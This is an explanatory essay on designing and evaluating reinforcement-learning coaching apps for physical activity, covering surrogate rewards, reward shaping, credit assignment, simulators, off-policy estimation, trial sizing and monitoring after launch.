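People will not answer every survey. In the earlier 12-week ADAPT study, the 28 people whose data Liu and colleagues used completed about 71% of their weekly check-ins. Ten answered all 11 that were analysed, and two answered only one. The new trial will also randomly replace the 12 questions with a three-question version in about half the weeks. If people respond as before, the algorithm will receive the full score in roughly 35% of weeks.

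For the other weeks, the algorithm uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about a person's score and gives more weight to those that fit the data. It bases the guesses on last week's score, steps and expectations, then corrects them with any new answers. In a simplified example, the prediction is 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the short survey implies 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Weighting each by its precision gives an estimate of 5.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.33. The algorithm uses the estimate as the reward and includes the uncertainty in its description of the person.

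In a week with no survey, the reward is therefore a forecast based largely on steps and expected feelings. For the two people who answered the survey once in 11 weeks, a coach like this would train mostly on its own forecasts.

Liu and colleagues also assume that, among people who find the app equally useful, those who enjoy exercise and those who dislike it are equally likely to answer. That seems doubtful, because someone who has had a miserable week of exercise may skip the questions about it even if they like the app.

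The algorithm cannot observe perceived usefulness directly, so it estimates it with a formula fitted to data from the earlier study. Daily check-in completion has a weight of 0.905 and Fitbit wear a weight of 0.232. Both are measured as shares of days, so an increase in check-ins raises the estimate about four times as much as the same increase in Fitbit wear. The formula also includes app page views and the previous estimate. Weekly app ratings helped define the hidden quantity that the formula approximates, but they have a weight of zero because the other signals made them redundant in the fit. In the trial, the estimate will mostly reflect whether people keep completing the check-in, which they might also stop doing because they no longer need the app.

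### Learning from 36 scores

ADAPT learns a separate policy for each person. Pooling data from all 75 people would give it up to 2,700 weekly scores to learn from instead of 36, but would also shift each person's policy towards what suits the average participant.

The coach learns by randomised least-squares value iteration, which estimates the value of sending a suggestion and of not sending one. The estimates come from a linear formula with 27 coefficients in the standard version. The method keeps many copies of the formula, each with different random disturbances. If sending has the higher estimated value in 73 of 100 copies, the coach sends a suggestion with 73% probability. This probability is kept between 10% and 90% so that the coach continues to try both actions.

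The algorithm applies the reward at the last decision on Saturday. For each earlier decision, it learns from the estimated value of the situation that followed, so a good score gradually raises the estimated value of the situations that led to it. Learning 27 coefficients this way from at most 36 scores is barely possible without help. The earlier study helps by supplying starting estimates, and Liu and colleagues tried three further changes.

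### A value for the whole week

The simplest change adds a second formula for the value of starting a week in a given condition, based only on the estimated score, its uncertainty and perceived usefulness. The algorithm then updates the value of Saturday's last decision using that weekly value instead of the value of Monday morning's decision. Information therefore passes between weeks in fewer steps, but the second formula adds coefficients that must be estimated from the same few scores.

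### Shaping by perceived usefulness

A drop in perceived usefulness takes an extra week to affect the score. Reward shaping gives the algorithm earlier notice by adding a term for the change in usefulness. If $\hat b$ is the estimated weekly score and $\hat e$ is estimated usefulness, the reward becomes

$$R_{w+1} = \hat b_{w+1} + \gamma\,\hat e_{w+1} - \hat e_w.$$

Suppose usefulness goes 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and there is no discounting. The added terms are −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which sum to −0.3. If it goes 0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 instead, the terms are −0.4, +0.5 and −0.4, and they again sum to −0.3. Everything between the endpoints cancels. With discounting, the added terms over $T$ weeks sum to

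$$\gamma^T \hat e_T - \hat e_0.$$

If coaching never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and usefulness stays within fixed limits, $\gamma^T \hat e_T$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\hat e_0$. The coach can't change where the person started, so this term shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

If usefulness itself were added to the reward, the coach would earn a bonus every week for keeping people busy with check-ins, even if that made exercise feel worse. Shaping instead gives the coach credit when usefulness rises and takes credit away when it falls. The Oralytics penalty has no guarantee comparable to that of shaping.

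The guarantee can fail in a study that ends, because $\hat e_T$ no longer disappears. Suppose two policies start at a usefulness of 0.5 and run for 36 weeks without discounting. The first collects 180.2 points of weekly scores and finishes with usefulness at 0.2, while the second collects 180.0 and finishes at 0.5. The first is better on the real goal, but shaping ranks it lower because its total falls to 179.9 while the second's stays at 180.0.

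The usual fix is to count usefulness as zero once the study ends. The sequence 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0 then gives rewards of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, which total −0.5, the same total as for every other path that starts at 0.5. Liu and colleagues mention such a condition in their supplement. Discounting also reduces the problem in a long study. With a discount factor of 0.9 a week, the 0.3-point difference in final usefulness shrinks to 0.007 points after 36 weeks, but only to 0.2 after four.

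ADAPT's algorithm always adds an estimated value for the following week, even at week 36, so the guarantee applies to a problem with no end date, whereas the simulations measure performance by a 36-week total. The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly an algorithm finds the best policy from noisy data.

### Splitting the weekly reward

Even a shaped reward arrives only once a week. Redistribution replaces it with 12 smaller rewards, one for each decision, based on what happened after that decision.

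The morning check-in asks how the person expects their next activity to feel, and both of the previous day's suggestions may have affected the answer. The algorithm therefore fits a model with a separate effect for each suggestion. It can distinguish these effects because the two suggestions vary independently, so the same person gets only the morning one on some days and only the afternoon one on others. For step counts, it estimates how many steps the suggestion added, so that a decision gets no credit for a walk the person would have taken anyway.

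Another model then finds weights that make the 12 contributions add up as closely as possible to the weekly reward. In a hypothetical example without shaping, each decision is worth 0.40 points plus 0.02 for every 100 steps that a suggestion added. In one week, the coach sends three suggestions, which add 500, 200 and 0 steps.

| Decisions | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion that added 500 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
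| Suggestion that added 200 steps | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Suggestion that added no steps | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nine decisions without a suggestion | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| Whole week | | 4.94 |

The algorithm now learns which suggestion worked, whereas before it had only a single score on Saturday night. But if the person's actual score was 5.30, no suggestion gets credit for the remaining 0.36. That remainder may be noise, in which case dropping it helps, or an effect that the steps, check-ins and other recorded signals missed. Redistribution therefore recreates the surrogate problem within a single week, with the weekly score as the late outcome.

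### What the simulations found

Liu and colleagues built a simulator from the data of the 28 people in the earlier study. In each of three settings, they simulated the 36-week trial 200 times with 75 people per trial, and compared every algorithm with never sending a suggestion and with deciding by coin toss. In the setting fitted to the data, a well-informed policy could raise a person's total score by 0.48 standard deviations over never sending. Strengthening the burden path reduced that possible gain to 0.28 in the second setting, and strengthening the benefit path increased it to 0.81 in the third.

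| Algorithm | Weekly discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9 | Indistinguishable from a coin toss in all three settings |
| Standard, shorter view | 0.5 | Worse than with 0.9 in all three |
| With a weekly value function | 0.9 | No better than standard, and slightly worse in the weakest setting |
| With shaping | 0.9 | Indistinguishable from a coin toss in all three settings |
| With shaping and redistribution | 0.9 | Better than a coin toss, by a little in the two weaker settings and clearly in the strongest |

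They chose the last design for the trial. Its advantage came from moving suggestions to the morning. In the fitted setting, the probability of sending rose to about 53% in the morning and fell to about 47% in the afternoon. At those rates, around six of the more than 200 suggestions per person move from afternoon to morning over the trial. Some individual changes were larger. For one simulated person who responded better in the morning, the morning probability reached about 71%.

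The standard algorithm kept suggestions close to 50% in both the morning and the afternoon. One reason may be that, in the simulations, its estimates of the suggestions' value started from zero instead of from the earlier study's results. With a discount factor of 0.5, the algorithm cut afternoon suggestions to about 42% without adding any in the morning. The change was the same in all three settings, so the algorithm was probably not responding to how well the suggestions worked.

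The comparison doesn't show whether shaping contributes anything. Shaping alone made no difference, and Liu and colleagues did not test redistribution alone, which might work just as well as the two combined.

A bigger reservation is that the simulator follows much the same diagram as the algorithm. Simulated suggestions affect the score through steps and expected feelings, which redistribution uses to assign credit, and the clearest gain came after the researchers had strengthened that path. When they checked the simulator against real data, on average between 90% and 98% of a person's measurements fell inside its 95% ranges. But those were largely the measurements used to build it, they cover 12 weeks of a planned 36, and a wide enough range will contain almost any measurement. The simulations are a reasonable way to choose between designs before a trial, but I would not expect them to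 predict how much good the chosen design does.

### Less noise through mediators

A mediator is a variable that carries an action's effect to the outcome, as steps do on the benefit path. In their work on when to send surveys, Gao and colleagues replace a reward that the coach may not observe with its expected value given the data so far. Even a coach that observes its reward could similarly reduce the noise by using the reward's expected value given the mediators.

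Suppose a score for commitment to being active has a standard deviation of 1, and mediators explain a quarter of its variance. The expected score given the mediators, used as a replacement reward, then has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a suggestion raises commitment by 0.2 points entirely through the mediators, the effect stays at 0.2 while the noise halves, so the algorithm needs only a quarter of the data. If only half the effect passes through them, the replacement reward rises by 0.1 points against noise of 0.5, and the algorithm needs as much data as before. If a pushy message gets people walking but makes them resent the coach, it can raise the replacement reward while lowering commitment.

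### Keeping the shared reward whole

Splitting a reward among suggestions usually assumes that their contributions add up, which is questionable when a lunchtime walk makes an evening suggestion pointless. ADAPT relaxes this assumption by letting each share depend on recent suggestions and activity. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by not splitting the reward.

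One example is a planned version of HeartSteps in which five decisions a day share one daily score for commitment to being active. Each day is called a bag. The rules can differ between decisions within a day, since a suggestion at 9 am has more time to affect the score than one at 8 pm. The algorithm therefore learns a separate value formula for each of the five times, and the pattern repeats every day.

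Gao, Lai and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do at least as well by recording what followed each suggestion that day, such as the person's steps, along with yesterday's commitment and engagement, as by recording only which suggestions it sent. Recording what followed lets the coach distinguish between days when it sent the same suggestions but the person responded differently. If the noon suggestion produced 800 steps, another at 3 pm may be unnecessary. If the person ignored it, the coach may need to try again or leave them alone.

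The proof assumes that the diagram is right. The learning method does not rely on a full model of how people behave, and in simulations built from HeartSteps data it still worked when some of the diagram's assumptions were wrong. However, five decisions still share one reward. Leaving that reward undivided is probably more practical for a day than for ADAPT's week, where the algorithm would need 12 formulas and would get one score a week instead of seven.

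### Learning while outcomes unfold

With late outcomes, a coach also has to wait longer to use what it learns from one person to help the next. But a person's six-month result becomes easier to predict each week, and a bandit algorithm can use the prediction as it improves.

Spotify built such a system for recommending new podcasts. The outcome is how much someone listens to a show over the 60 days after the recommendation. The algorithm, introduced in *Impatient Bandits* (2023), forecasts each show's average outcome and tracks how uncertain each forecast is. It updates both as each day's listening data arrives. To choose a show, it draws a random value from each forecast and recommends the show with the highest draw, so shows with uncertain forecasts still get recommended sometimes and the algorithm can learn how well they do.

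A coaching team could choose between whole programmes in this way. Suppose that across past programmes, average activity at week 26 had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and its correlation was 0.6 with activity at week 4 and 0.9 with activity at week 13. A new programme is 10 minutes above average at week 4, but only 2 minutes above at week 13.

| Data so far | Forecast for week 26, relative to average | Standard deviation | Chance of being above average |
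|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Week 4 | +6 | 8 | 77% |
| Week 13 | +1.8 | 4.4 | 66% |

At week 4, the algorithm would give the programme to more new users, but not to all of them. By week 13, it would give it to a smaller share than at week 4. This ignores chance differences between users and assumes that the week 4 figure adds no information once the week 13 figure is known.

An algorithm that treats a surrogate index as the true outcome lacks this caution. With enough users, it would become certain about the +6, because it accounts for the error in measuring week 4 but not for the chance that week 4 is a poor guide to the final outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast with the method used at *The Boston Globe*. It also proves that the benefit of using partial results depends on how much they reveal about the final ones.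 If they reveal nothing, the paper's algorithm has only the ordinary guarantee for a bandit with delayed rewards, but if they reveal a lot, it can make good choices before any 60-day outcome is complete.

In a live test at Spotify, a recommender that used partial outcomes did significantly better than one that didn't, and the company now uses the approach in its main system. Spotify had a large number of past shows from which to learn how early listening relates to later listening. A coaching team may have three or four past programmes, which is too few to estimate a correlation of 0.6 with any confidence. The method also assigns each person one action and follows the result, so it can help a team choose a programme but not identify which of the programme's 360 messages worked.

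### When the weekly score is the wrong target

All of these methods assign credit for whatever reward the designers chose, so they cannot help if raising the weekly score does not cause people to stay active. If enjoyment and lasting activity go together only because healthier people have more of both, ADAPT's algorithm could identify exactly which suggestions make exercise more enjoyable without making anyone more active after the coaching ends.

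Better credit assignment could make the coach worse at building a routine. The survey arrives on Sunday evening, so a pleasant walk on Saturday may raise the scores more than one on Tuesday. An algorithm accurate enough to detect this difference could learn to save its suggestions for Saturday, and the scores would rise even if a walk on Tuesday did more to build a routine.

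## Testing the reward against long-term behaviour

Designers have to measure what people do months later to find out whether a reward, such as ADAPT's weekly score, leads to lasting behaviour. This is slow and expensive, so cheaper tests should come first, because they can rule out bad designs before anyone spends six months testing them.

| Test, in order | Data it needs | What it can establish |
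|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An earlier study, plus assumptions | Whether the algorithm learns, if people behave as assumed |
| Estimate from old data | Records of randomised actions and what followed | How a new policy would probably have done over a similar period |
| Long randomised trial | New users followed for months | Whether one reward leads to more lasting behaviour than another |
| Monitoring after launch | Late outcomes for each new group of users | Whether the reward still works as the coach and its users change |

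### Simulation

To build a simulator, often called a testbed, a team fits a model to each person's data from an earlier study. The model might cover the person's usual steps at each time of day, how many steps a suggestion adds and how often they skip a survey. The team then runs the candidate algorithm on simulated users drawn from these models, and repeats the trial hundreds of times to see how much the results vary by chance. Liu and colleagues also built ADAPT's planned timetable and its missing data into their simulator, since an algorithm that learns well from complete records may fail when people skip surveys.

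A simulation is good at exposing programming errors and algorithms that learn too slowly, but it can't show how people respond to something the earlier study never tried. For example, the best number of toothbrushing messages depended on whether messages could drive people away, so the number that did best in a simulator would depend on what its builder assumed about that. The Oralytics simulations had habituation built in, so they are not evidence that real people habituate.

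Designers should therefore vary the assumptions, including ones they think unlikely. They could try no fatigue, fatigue that fades within a week and fatigue that never fades. A design that performs nearly as well as the best one under every assumption is usually safer than one that performs best under one assumption and fails under another.

At least one version of the simulation should make the reward misleading. For example, each prompted walk could reduce how much the simulated person walks after the coaching ends. The designers can then run their planned trial on these simulated users to check whether their analysis detects the harm they built in. If it doesn't, they need a better analysis.

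### Language models as stand-in users

A team with no earlier data could use a language model to simulate users. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated responses with about 11,600 real ones from four studies. Three of the studies, including the Delft persuasion study, were about preparing to quit smoking, and the fourth offered people challenges to help them cope with stress and low mood.

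The researchers described a person's state and the coach's action to five open-weight models. The state might be feeling confident but seeing little point in preparing to quit, and the action might be giving feedback from a human. Each model predicted the person's response and their next state. The researchers trained policies on 500 such predictions per action and tested the policies in simulators built from the real data.

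All the policies beat the worst or random policy used for comparison. Only Llama-3.3-70B came close to the best possible policy, and only in the study of human feedback, where the coach had just two actions to choose from. In the study of coping challenges, Llama-3.3-70B was the only model to beat a policy that used no information about how people respond. Generating more than about 200 predictions per action added almost nothing, whereas 40 to 200 real responses per action captured people's reactions more accurately than any number of generated ones.

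Human volunteers who got the same descriptions did about as well as the best models, so Albers and colleagues think that other models are unlikely to do much better. That doesn't follow, because the volunteers were judging strangers and were often wrong. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. For a designer interested in maintenance, the bigger limitation is that the real responses came within days of the coach's action, so they can't show whether a language model can predict who will still be active in six months.

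### Estimating a new policy from old data

If an earlier coach chose its actions at random with known probabilities, designers can use its records to estimate how a different policy would have done. Ozolcer and Bae did this for single replies, giving more weight to replies that matched the new policy. The method fails over long sequences because too few records match the new policy throughout. The first HeartSteps study sent an activity suggestion with a probability of 0.6 at each of 210 decision points. The chance that someone who was always available received a suggestion every time is $0.6^{210}$, or less than 1 in $10^{46}$, so nobody's full record matches a policy of always sending.

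Liao, Klasnja and Murphy (2019), in *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health*, avoid this problem by learning from single steps. They estimate a policy's long-run average reward $\eta$ from the equation

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R + Q(S',A')\right] = \eta + Q(s,a).$$

$R$ is the reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and the action the new policy would take there. $Q$ is how much more total reward than average the person can expect from a given starting point. Suppose each suggestion makes one in five rested people tired of suggestions, and one in ten tired people recovers by the next decision. If a coach always sent suggestions, two-thirds of its users would eventually be tired, and the designers can calculate this without following anyone for that long.

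The researchers used 42 days of data from 37 people to estimate long-run averages for a planned year-long study. Sending suggestions only at home or work gave about 22% (55 steps) more in the next half-hour than sending none, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% fewer steps to about 49% more. When the same policy was compared with sending a suggestion whenever the person was available, the interval ran from about 15% fewer steps to 24% more, so the data can't show which of these two policies is better.

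These long-run estimates assume that people in the same recorded state respond the same way throughout the year. That may not hold, because the effect of suggestions faded in the same study. The recorded state included the number of notifications in the past week, which could capture a recent overload but not the app's novelty wearing off. Liao and colleagues warn that unrecorded burden or disengagement can make the assumption false. They also excluded four people who dropped out early, and the coach may have suited those people least.

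A small unrecorded change can make a large difference over a year. Suppose a suggestion adds 50 steps, but at each of five decisions a day there is a 0.1% chance that the person starts ignoring suggestions for good. Over the first 42 days, an average of about 10% of people are ignoring them, so the average gain is 45 steps. Over a full year, the average share ignoring them is 54%, and the average gain is 23 steps. Designers who assumed the 42-day average would hold for the year would overestimate the gain by almost a factor of two.

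The HeartSteps analysis also measures success by step counts over half an hour, so it can't test whether those counts are a good reward. That test is possible only if the original trial measured the long-term outcome too.

### A long trial that stops the coaching for some people

The direct test is to train two coaches on different rewards, assign people to them at random and measure activity months later. If it also matters what people do without the coach, the designers can stop the coaching halfway through for a randomly chosen half of each group. Here are invented results at six months, in extra steps a day compared with a group that got random messages for the first three months and then none.

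| Coach trained on | Coaching continues | Coaching stopped at three months |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day steps | +200 | +20 |
| Activity during a fortnight without messages | +150 | +110 |

The first coach is better for people who will keep using it, and the second for people who won't. Everyone has to keep the same wristband and charging reminders, or the measurement will change along with the coaching. People who miss the coach can have it back after the six-month check.

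Random messages make a better comparison than no messages, because people who get none can tell which group they are in. In PEARL, 13.5% of the group without messages withdrew, compared with 10.6% of the other groups combined. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because participants had read in the consent form that their group would affect which messages they got.

The team must also decide whether the coaches keep learning during the trial. If it freezes them, the result applies to a known policy but perhaps not to next year's version. If they keep learning, each should use data only from its own group. Sigerson and colleagues point out that separating the data can make the tested version differ from the one users get after launch.

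### How many people it takes

A study of immediate effects can be tiny. The first HeartSteps study needed only 32 people to detect a small effect on half-hour steps, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), because it randomised each of them up to 210 times. For a late outcome, each person counts once. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

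$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between people. PEARL's plan required 1,392 people per group to detect 200 steps a day, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1,880 steps. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Requirement | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect 200 steps a day | 1,392 |
| Detect 100 steps, if the effect halves by month six | about 5,570 |
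| The same, if only 57% of those enrolled remain analysable | about 9,700 |
| The same, comparing only the half whose coaching stopped | about 19,400 |

The 57% comes from PEARL and could be too low or too high for another trial. Some of the excluded participants walked too much to be eligible, which earlier screening could have caught. But PEARL lasted only 60 days, and more people will stop wearing their devices over six months.

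A better analysis can reduce the number of people a trial needs. PEARL's standard error for the second-month comparison with random messages was about 83 steps. The published standard deviations give almost exactly this figure if one treats the steps before and during the study as coming from different people. But someone who walks a lot in one month usually does so in the next. If the correlation between a person's steps before and during the study were 0.6, adjusting for each person's starting level would reduce the standard error to about 54 steps, and the lead of 147 steps would have been significant. Detecting a difference of 100 steps would then take about 4,400 analysable people per group instead of 5,570, though the correlation is probably weaker after six months.

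### Cheaper designs

**A small permanent holdout** is a randomly chosen group that never gets the new coach. With 20,000 analysable users, a 5% holdout would reliably detect differences as small as about 170 steps a day, compared with about 75 for an even split. Detecting a difference of 100 steps with a 5% holdout would take about 58,000 users, including 2,900 in the holdout, so the method suits a company with a popular app more than a clinic. The comparison covers every version of the coach released during the test, so it shows whether the coaching as a whole works but not which change to the reward helped.

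How a team analyses the holdout also matters. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a 12-week comparison in the Healthy 365 app between people who got one notification a day and similar people who got none. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in one direction only. A team that tests only for benefit can't detect whether its messages do harm. The researchers also plotted activity against the number of notifications people opened, but keener people probably open more, so the plot may not show the effect of the notifications.

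**Long follow-up of a random subset** costs less than measuring everyone. Suppose each group has 5,000 people with week 4 data, and the team pays 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to wear a wristband at six months. The team forecasts the late outcome for all 5,000, then corrects each group's average by the mean forecast error in its subset. The corrected estimates are right on average even if the surrogacy condition fails. If active minutes have a standard deviation of 80 and the index explains 20% of the variance, the standard error is 3.3 minutes, compared with 3.6 from the subset alone, so the forecast helps only slightly.

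### Checking that the coach learned anything

Coaches trained on two different rewards may produce the same long-term result because neither learned much. A coach can also appear to have learned when it hasn't. If a few suggestions come before active half-hours by chance, the algorithm raises its estimate of their benefit, and a chart of the estimates can look like steady progress.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, checked for this in a later HeartSteps study. For each of the 63 people with enough data, they calculated how often the algorithm expected a suggestion to help. For 18 of them, it did so at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time, which looks like a clear conclusion about the person. As in the Oralytics trial, the researchers then reran the algorithm 500 times with suggestions that had no effect. About a fifth of the reruns produced more than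 18 such people, so the original count could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the estimates was more informative. For 17 of the 18 people, the algorithm nearly always predicted that suggestions would help, and no rerun produced that many. Suggestions seemed useless for only one person in the real data but for more in every rerun, probably because the algorithm subtracts its penalty for recent messages from an effect that is zero in the reruns. Taken individually, 13 of the 18 results were unlikely to be due to chance.

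The same check can show which information is worth including. The algorithm had apparently learned to treat people differently according to how variable their recent activity was at that time of day, and chance couldn't explain this. It showed no sign of doing the same with app engagement, which the designers had expected to matter. But the check only covers steps taken within half an hour, so a coach could pass it while learning from a reward that does nothing for later behaviour.

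### Judging an early measure by its decisions

When long-term results arrive, designers can check whether the early measure would have led them to the same decision. The platform experts mostly used this standard. Sigerson and colleagues note that it may be easier to meet than predicting the size of the effect accurately, and in several situations it is too lenient.

Frequent agreement between the early and late measures can mislead when most changes do nothing, as at Netflix, where agreement was bound to be high. It can also mislead when some mistakes do much more harm than others. If 19 correct decisions each gain 2 active minutes a week and one wrong decision loses 60, the early measure agrees with the late one 95% of the time, yet people end up with 22 fewer active minutes a week. Adding up the minutes gained and lost would expose this. Agreement is also not enough when the decision depends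 on the size of the effect, such as whether an app does enough good to replace phone calls from a nurse. And past agreement on versions that people designed gives little assurance that the measures will still agree once an algorithm searches for whatever raises the early one most.

A coaching team will have few trials in which to compare early and late results. If it runs five and the results agree in all of them, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 55%. The two can also disagree because the late result is noisy. When the standard error of a late comparison is as large as the true difference, the late result has the wrong sign 16% of the time, so even a perfect early measure would agree with it only 84% of the time.

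### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the team should plot the early forecast and the late outcome for each cohort (people who joined in the same period). The figures in this invented example are gains in weekly active minutes over a group that gets random messages. Comparing against that group removes most of the seasonal effect.

| Joined in | Gain forecast at week 4 | Gain measured at six months | Shortfall |
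|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| April | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| July | 25 | 11 | 14 |

The coach seems to be improving quickly when judged only by the forecasts, but the late outcomes do not improve. This suggests that the algorithm has learned to raise the early measure without making people more active later.

The July result isn't available until the following January, so the team also needs faster warnings. It can compare dropout between groups every week. It can also compare activity after prompts with activity at times randomly assigned no prompt. If steps rise after prompts but fall at unprompted times, the coach may be only changing when people walk, or it may be making them dependent on reminders. Total daily steps would help distinguish these, because moving a walk to another time leaves the total unchanged.

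Some sudden changes will be software faults. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes several from Oralytics and from MiWaves, an app to reduce cannabis use. In Oralytics, the central software failed to wait for all the message schedules and sent some participants blank ones. In MiWaves, staff removed fraudulent participants on the first day without informing the algorithm, and some people then got the treatment chosen for someone else. The teams sorted possible faults by severity and agreed beforehand how the system would respond, such as by choosing messages by coin toss when the algorithm failed. They also recorded the date of each fault and the people it affected, so that nobody would later mistake it for a change in behaviour.

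A reward needs a similar rule, which the team should write down before launch. Otherwise, a team with excellent week 4 figures can blame poor late results on a bad winter or a new phone model. For a cohort with 800 people in each group, the standard error of the shortfall is again about 3.6 minutes. The rule might be that if the shortfall exceeds 7 minutes, the coach stops learning and returns to the last policy that passed, and the team refits the forecast before training resumes. This would cause a false alarm in about one cohort in 40. It would catch a true shortfall of 14 minutes about 97% of the time, but one of 6 minutes less than 40% of the time.
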